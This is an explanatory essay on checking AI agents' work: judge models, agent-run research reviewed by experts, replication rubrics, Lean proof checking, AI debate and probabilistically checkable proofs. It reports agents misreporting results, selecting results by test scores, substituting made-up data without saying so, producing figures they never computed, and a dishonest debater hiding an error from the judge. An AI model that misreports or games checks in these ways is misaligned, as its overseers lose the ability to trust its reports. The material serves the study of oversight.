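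Results from the Universal Verifier support the same conclusion. Rosset and colleagues gave an older judge, WebVoyager, the same GPT-5.2 model that their verifier uses. WebVoyager's outcome kappa on the first set rose from 0.31 to 0.43, still well below the verifier's 0.64. Both judges had the same model and the same recordings, so the gap must come from how they used the evidence.

When the judge has only a recording, using a stronger model can improve accuracy about as much as searching the recording better. On a set of hard recorded runs, Gemini 3 Flash was right 57.0% of the time when it judged each run in a single call, and 70.4% when it explored the recording with VeriCUA. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% in a single call. On the full set, which includes easier runs, it did better than VeriCUA, with 89.7% against 87.2%. Because Opus is a stronger model as well as a different one, these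 results don't show that using a different model helps in itself. Testing that would require giving the same evidence to equally strong judges from different families, and none of these papers was designed to make that comparison.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues always used Qwen3.7-Plus as the critic, so their results offer a rough test. If sharing a family were the main problem, the two Qwen workers should have gained the least from its reviews. On Terminal-Bench they gained the most, about 15 and 10 points on average over the four review designs, while the other five workers gained between 3 and 9. On SWE-bench Verified, however, they gained only about 1 and 4 points, while Kimi gained 17. The Qwen workers also responded well to plain reminders on Terminal-Bench, so their large gains there may have little to do with the critic. The results show only that a critic from the same family was still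 useful.

So the reply seems right about mistakes that other records can expose, provided the judge looks in the right place. Access to the files isn't enough. A judge with the same files as VeriHarness, but without its procedure and list of typical errors, gained only about half as much from choosing among attempts. When the researchers let the model extend that list from its own failures, it added a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the other attempts.

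A judge that checks the misread date, 04/03, against the same invoice has no better reason than the worker to read it as 3 April, whichever company made the model. Another invoice from that supplier dated 04/17 would show that the supplier writes the month first, because 17 can only be a day. The owner could add a rubric line telling the judge to confirm each supplier's date format from an invoice with a day above 12.

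## Research carried out by AI agents

The results of new research can rarely be checked against a known answer, because research is done to find answers that aren't already known. A second invoice can settle how a supplier writes its dates, but a reviewer of new research has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which requires knowing the subject well.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper and couldn't look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

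### Two papers, two rejections

For one question, the agent had to find out whether people can measure and control a language model's "personas" by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Personas are stable habits of behaviour, such as being cheerful or cautious.

The other question was how to build an alarm that warns when a model's predictions may be getting worse. Suppose the firm's owner uses a model to predict, from a table of past invoices, which customers will pay late. If her customers change, the predictions may get worse, but she won't know until the payments are due. The alarm should go off before then, but not when the data change harmlessly, for example from pounds to euros. The agent had to build it for a new kind of model, called a prior-fitted network, using what happens inside that model.

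Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for graphics processors, and a computer with full internet access. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and returned complete papers with code that reproduces the results. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

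The authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits, and that the results didn't carry over when it tried ten. He also distrusted the main measure. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then counted how many of the model's words came from a list for that trait, so a model that had only picked up some vocabulary would score well.

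Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, found that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper then offered a simpler alarm that doesn't use the model's internals, but it closely resembled two published methods. The main text and the appendix described this alarm differently. The agent had also written its own version of a rival method without comparing it to the original code, which was public.

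Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews, and both recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own.

### What the judgement took

A careful reader could have found some of these faults, such as the contradiction between the text and the appendix. But Nguyen needed his knowledge of the earlier methods to see that the simpler alarm wasn't new. Kirgis and colleagues write that a review this deep takes an expert days, which is why they studied only two papers.

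Under the break-even rule, delegation can be worthwhile even when checking takes days. If a project takes a researcher 60 working days and a review takes three, delegation breaks even when one attempt in 20 succeeds. But these reviewers could judge the work in days because they had already spent months on the question. On a question that nobody has worked on yet, a reviewer would need longer or would miss more.

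Ordinary peer review takes less effort but is less reliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

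The agents also had AI reviewers. One, a helper that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the authors later found, including the hand-picked traits, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats, and in their final reports they cited a more lenient reviewing tool that had rated early drafts favorably.

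Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites another experiment, in which AI reviewers were fooled into accepting up to 82% of fabricated papers under some of the conditions tested.

### What two cases can prove

The agents might have failed because of a poor harness, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas, so it had little left to test its best one properly or write the paper.

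The rerun was better at finding and using data that had changed in the real world. Otherwise the researchers saw much the same faults, including experiments that were too small and the lack of a new contribution. This makes it less likely that a single model or harness caused the faults. But it covered a question the researchers had already used, and they give no scores from the original authors for the rerun.

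Two rejections say little about how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators guessed at the chance of an acceptable paper, and their median guess was 30%. At that rate, both papers would fail 49% of the time:

(1 − 0.3)² = 0.49

An agent that succeeds on three questions out of four would still fail both questions about once in 16 tries. The logs are stronger evidence than the number of failures because they show the same habits in both runs. Each agent dropped its ambitious ideas early, never started over, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

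The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative claim. Newer models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them.

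### One choice, from the first day to the conclusion

To test an alarm, the agent needed data that had changed in a way that made predictions worse. Nguyen writes that plenty of real examples exist, but the agent instead took ordinary tables and altered them itself.

It then tried six approaches, including signals based on the model's attention. Within the first 14 hours, all six had failed on the altered tables. With more than 100 hours left, the agent decided to write a paper about why such signals don't work, and it never changed that plan. In ten rounds of review and revision, it mainly qualified and defended the negative result.

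The agent waited until its last experiments to use data that had changed in the real world, and then used it to confirm what it had already concluded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its simpler alarm scored 0.76 on tables the agent had altered itself but 0.60 on the real changes, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing. The paper claims that this alarm beats two existing methods, but the agent compared them only on the altered tables.

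The paper's mistake is to conclude that no signal can work because the signals the agent tried failed on these tables. Every number in the paper could be correct, and Nguyen even says that, in his experience, those signals don't work. Rerunning the code would produce the same scores and miss the mistake, because the faulty inference isn't in the code.

One of the alterations could have only one result. To imitate a change in how customers behave, the agent left the inputs alone and moved every label to the next category. For the owner, this would mean swapping "paid late" and "paid on time" for the new invoices and changing nothing else. But the alarm checks only the invoices, before anyone has paid, and if they look the same as before, no such alarm can detect the change, whatever kind of model it monitors. The paper nevertheless presents this as one of its two main findings.

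A reviewer who had seen the plan on the first day might have objected to the altered tables within minutes. By the last day, the same objection applied to nearly every result.

An early choice can also be close to arbitrary. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes tests of two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out a project from first idea to finished paper. In one test, the systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes and could report two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many shapes, and the other to sequences with many colours.

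The researchers mislabelled some of the test data so that the shape and colour measures would disagree, and for a simple baseline method the two differed by three to five points. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20. It chose what to report while planning and didn't change it later. It used the shape measure even where that made the results look worse, so it doesn't seem to have been choosing the measure with the better result. Someone reading a paper that gave only the shape score would have no reason to ask about the colour score.

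### Finding faults from the paper or from the logs

A finished paper also hides the attempts that its author discarded. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless methods, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the paper describes only that one, it reads exactly like a paper about a method that worked the first time.

The researchers tested whether the two systems select results in this way. They gave each system five candidate studies and let it choose the best one to develop or report. In machine learning, this choice should depend on training and validation data, with the test data kept for a final check. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the worst candidate had the best score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of trials afterward. For Agent Laboratory,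 the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Some papers also left out what data the system used. In one experiment, a random fifth of the test labels were wrong, so a legitimate method could score only about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two runs of this experiment. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and the papers didn't always mention this.

To test how much an auditor can detect, the researchers collected 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was rare, they planted it by changing the code and logs. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looked for the fault twice, once with only the paper and once with the logs and code as well.

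| Fault | Found from the paper alone | Found with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data leaked into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Only the best of many results reported | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

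The judge was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it had the logs and code.

In practice, fewer than half of all papers may have a given fault. Suppose one in ten does. A paper that passes the paper-only audit then still has a 9.6% chance of having the fault, so that audit is almost worthless. If the judge also has the logs and code, a pass lowers the chance to about 3%. But the judge would also flag 270 of the 900 sound papers in every 1,000, and only about 22% of the papers it flagged would have the fault. Someone would have to check each flagged paper, so the audit works better for deciding which papers to read closely than for rejecting them.

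The judge knew which fault to look for and had rules for detecting it, help that a real auditor might not have. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers didn't test human auditors, and both the judge and the audited systems are now old. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites higher accuracy from a 2026 version of the study, 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the other records. The gap is a little wider than before.

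In *FARS* (2026), a report on a fully automated research system, human reviewers compared every claim with the code, logs and raw outputs. They found numbers they couldn't trace to any experiment, code that didn't match its description, and references that didn't exist. Checking the underlying work helps with human research too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and one noted that an AI reviewer had found a bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript.

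Logs and code are most useful when the paper conceals something. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues concealed very little, and Nguyen praised the alarm paper's honest account of its limitations. The logs show when the agent gave up on its ideas, but recognising that it had given up too soon still took an expert.

### Breaking research into small items

Researchers have also tried to make the judgement easier by dividing it up, much as rubrics do for computer-use agents. The best-known attempt is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which agents must replicate 20 published AI papers without using the authors' code.

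The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The next level covers the separate experiments, which are divided into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these smallest items, or about 416 per paper. Some are about whether the code looks right, others about whether it ran, and others about whether the results match the paper. Each item gets a pass or a fail, and the score at every higher level is a weighted average of the scores below it.

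Writing a rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval, with help from one of the paper's authors. That help matters because, according to *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), the published papers fully specify only 45.4% of PaperBench's requirements.

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a judge model for most of it. They compared several judges with human grades on five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper, while the larger o1 scored 0.84 and cost $830. Random guessing scored 0.49. A judge with 83% accuracy would get about 70 of 416 items wrong. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total score, but the judge's grade on any one item is not reliable enough to depend on.

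The best agent in the main test, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. These scores are now out of date, but the method is still in use.

### A high score and a wrong conclusion

A weighted average gives credit for every part that works, while a conclusion can fail because of a single part that doesn't. Suppose a rubric gives 40% of the weight to the code, 30% to running it and 30% to matching the results. An agent passes 95% of the code items, all of the running items and 60% of the results:

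0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.86

An agent that scores 86% on a replication still hasn't reproduced the paper's main claim if the failed items include the comparison between the new method and the old one. It may even have found the opposite result.

Starace and colleagues found something similar when they graded only the code. The o1 model scored 43.4% on the code items and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and the two kinds of score correlated weakly, at 0.48. Code that looks right to a judge may not run, or may run but give different results.

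The rubric also takes the published paper as its standard. If the paper's conclusion is wrong because the data were badly chosen, an agent that repeats every step will still get full marks.

More recent benchmarks report partial and complete success separately. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best one earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (14%). On 71 tasks, none of the ten succeeded completely. The agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but did worst at validating the results. *PRBench* (2026) tested agents on published physics papers. The best agent scored 34%, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish. Some agents produced plausible figures that they hadn't computed. These scores can't be compared with the original PaperBench scores because the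 tasks differ too much.

No one can write the items about matching results for a question that nobody has answered. Before the agent starts, though, an expert could still write items about the early choices: which data count as a fair test, which measures the agent must report, and how many failures on how much data would justify giving up on an idea. For the alarm question, a one-line item could have required the agent to use data that had changed in the real world. Several of the objections that Africa and Nguyen wrote after the agents had finished would have made good items on such a list.

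## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

Mathematicians can write a proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. A person who relies on that check doesn't have to read any of the steps, even if the proof took years to find and has millions of them.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking such proofs. In Lean, one of the best known, three lines are enough to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

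```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) : a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The top line states that, for natural numbers a, b, m and n, if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. The next line replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, which leaves 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) to prove. The last line multiplies out the bracket, using a rule already proved in Lean's library. Both sides are now the same, so the proof is complete. If the statement had claimed that a + b equals 2 * (m * n), Lean would have reported an error.

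Lean expands the lines of a proof into a full derivation, in which every step applies one of a small set of fixed rules. A small program called the kernel then checks the derivation. Mistakes by the rest of the software, or by an AI model that wrote the proof, don't endanger the result, because the kernel rejects faulty derivations. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through, so programmers have written independent kernels that recheck the same proofs.

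The proof covers every pair of even numbers, while a test suite might try only a few, such as 2 + 4 and 6 + 8. But the proof takes effort to write. Lean proofs are lengthy and often pedantic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts it, because they must include the steps that a human reader would fill in.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has practically no chance of writing 10,000 correct steps in a row, but Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so the agent can try another. A person spends almost no time checking the steps, so by the break-even rule delegation can be worthwhile even if very few attempts succeed.

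### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges in pyramids, which fills about 74%. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all of the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway.

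Hales had already started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 years of work. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) describes the result. The longest calculation, which checked thousands of inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours. Anyone who doubts it could repeat it for around $500 at ten cents per processor-hour.

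What a reader has to check is now very short. For any packing of balls of radius 1, the theorem says that there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1,

number of ball centres within a sphere of radius r ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

Dividing πr³/√18 by r³ gives π/√18, or about 0.74, which is Kepler's density. The other term allows for balls near the edge and becomes negligible as r grows. Comparing this statement and the definition of a packing with Kepler's claim takes a mathematician much less time than the referees spent on the proof.

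The team used two proof assistants, HOL Light for most of the proof and Isabelle for one part. They translated the statement of that part from Isabelle to HOL Light by hand, so a person also has to confirm that the two versions mean the same thing.

### What people still have to check

Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. If it replaced the last two lines of the example, Lean would accept the theorem with a warning. A finished proof shouldn't contain `sorry`, but the keyword is useful for drafts and for setting problems. For example, the leaderboard on Lean's website shows the warning on a theorem that competitors have to prove.

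An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean depends on three standard axioms, but an extra one can hide the same gap as `sorry`. A one-line command lists all the axioms behind a theorem. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) took the absence of `sorry` to mean that every step had been verified. This conclusion was slightly premature, because the absence of `sorry` doesn't rule out extra axioms.

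These checks take minutes, but deciding whether the formal statement matches the author's claim can take much longer. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 100 − 120 = 0. Suppose the owner's agent writes a program and proves that it marks an invoice as settled only when the amount minus the payment is zero. If the amounts are natural numbers, the program can mark a £100 invoice as settled when she has paid £120. The proof is correct, but the theorem doesn't rule out overpayments.

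The assumptions need the same attention. If they contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. They can also contain most of what a reader thinks the author has proved. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) presents a Lean library about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The library compiles with no unproved steps and only the three standard axioms, but it contains no Navier-Stokes object. Its theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and the equations enter only through the assumptions. The paper discloses this, but someone who knew only that the library compiles could easily mistake it for a proof about fluids.

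### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find a proof that a flow can break down this way, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

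Clay's official description of the Navier-Stokes problem requires a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D. OpenAI's theorem covers C and D, in which an outside force may drive the fluid. Statements A and B, which have no such force, remain open. Most people mean the version without a force when they speak of the problem, so the theorem is narrower than many headlines suggested. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

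Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the two differ. One estimate in the written proof requires the input to have four more derivatives than the output. The closest estimates in the Lean code require five, so they are weaker. The written proof and the code also differ in a bound on the pressure and in the argument for it.

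A simpler example shows how a correct Lean proof can come from a wrong written one. Bastounis and his coauthors asked ChatGPT to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem without checking the written proof.

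Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a driven fluid can break down. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another proof, because a human referee still has to check that estimate.

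Nobody seems to have refuted the theorem. In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in it, though it faced further scrutiny. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge have accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. A proof assistant can't settle that dispute because it is about credit.

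### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release was much larger and only partly formalised. Its announcement of 6 October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, presented 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

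Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some unformalised results may contain errors. It promises to correct mistakes quickly and keep the earlier versions public.

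The share of manuscripts with Lean proofs seems to vary by field. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his speciality. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One reason could be that Lean's library still lacks the building blocks for many areas of mathematics, as a researcher told Scientific American.

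Even the label "formalised" needs checking. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the more prominent families and labelled the headline result as formalised in 19, two of them after only a partial inspection. In five other families, the Lean proof covered only a companion result. Xie based these labels on the repository's contents and didn't run any of the Lean code, so they don't show that a kernel has accepted the proofs.

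The first serious error was found within a day. A wrong sign invalidated the main argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Infobae's November article, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the problems.

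Many of the other errors may be repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, though he thinks some proofs may contain serious errors.

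Ordinary AI review doesn't reliably find such errors. In one case from the same paper, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the repaired proof, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it.

Human review will be slow. Some of the manuscripts run to 170–200 pages, and if each of the 216 families without a Lean proof took an expert two weeks, reviewing them all would take one person more than eight years. Some of the writing is also very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as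 a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### Why small steps aren't enough

Splitting an informal proof into small steps and having someone object to the bad one may not be enough to check it. AI debate, a proposed method for supervising models, works this way. One model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a person judges. If the answer is wrong, the honest model is meant to point to the faulty step, so that the person has to judge only that step.

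*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes why this can fail. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that nobody can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but every step looks about equally likely to be true.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing what divides it. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because nothing from 2 up to its square root divides it. He splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One of the two claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. She picks one half and he splits it again. After about 1,000 rounds they reach a single number, and she wins only if she guessed right every time.

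A computer could check any one of those final numbers with a single division, but there are about 10³⁰⁰ of them, and only one is a divisor. The judge could rely on the quick test here instead, though many questions have no such test.

The judge can't side with a debater just for saying there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any correct argument. A correct 100-step argument and a flawed one may look the same if every step in both looks 99% likely to be correct.

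Lean avoids this problem because its kernel checks every step, so nobody has to guess where to look. This works for proofs that are written in a formal language and are short enough for a computer to check. Debate is meant for arguments that depend on human judgement or are too long to check this way.

### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a different form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, splits its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover then says which probabilities are too high or too low, and the debate continues with one of the disputed claims, which the prover splits again. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly.

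In the 100-step argument, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the compounding formula gives the whole argument only a 37% chance, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion, even though nobody has found the faulty step. A dishonest prover could object to the estimates, but this helps only if it can tell which ones are wrong, and it can't do that if it built the argument so that nobody, including itself, can find the flaw.

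But the estimator may also give a probability of 99% to the steps of an honest prover's correct 100-step argument. For the whole argument to reach 95%, the steps would need to average about 99.95%, which a judge can hardly tell from 99%. The researchers therefore assume that the honest prover has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

Suppose the prover has three independent lines of evidence, each sufficient on its own and each 80% likely to be sound. The chance that at least one is sound is

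1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

If the estimator lowers each probability to 79%, the result is still 99.1%. The result is much less stable for a long chain in which every step is necessary, as in many mathematical proofs.

Brown-Cohen and his coauthors prove that, under the stability assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. They also assume that the person judges the smallest claims reliably. It isn't clear how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether training would produce models that play the game as well as the theory requires.

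### Checking a proof by reading a few places

If one step of a 10,000-step proof is faulty, a reader who checks ten random steps has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem shows that a checker can have a much better chance of finding an error if the author first rewrites the proof in a special form. Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several other computer scientists proved the theorem in 1992.

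The checker reads a small number of randomly chosen places in the rewritten proof, and this number doesn't grow with the proof's length. If the claim is true and the author followed the instructions, the checker always accepts. If the claim is false, the checker rejects at least half of the time, whatever the author wrote. Ten independent checks would miss a false claim at most once in 1,024 cases:

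(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

The special form makes this possible by spreading any error over most of the text. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so changing a line even slightly moves nearly every point on it. More complicated curves, called polynomials, have a similar property. Two different polynomials of degree 1,199 or less can share at most 1,199 points.

Suppose the owner draws such a curve through her 1,200 invoice amounts and records its value at a million further points. If someone alters one amount, the new curve still passes through the other 1,199. The two curves can't meet anywhere else, so all million further values change. Comparing any one of them with the old record would reveal the alteration, while checking a random entry in the plain list would reveal it only one time in 1,200.

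The actual constructions are more complicated because the checker has no old record to compare with. It has to test, again by reading only a few places, that the author used the special form and that the proof inside it follows the rules. The rewritten proof is also longer than the original, and someone has to produce it.

Ordinary work has no such form. Its errors are often few, so checking random parts of an edited document can easily miss the one bad round of edits. To spread the errors out, the owner would need exact rules for what makes an entry correct. Such rules could cover the arithmetic but not how a supplier writes its dates. If her ledger gives 4 March for an invoice dated 3 April, the curve passes through the wrong date, and all of the million further values are consistent with that date.
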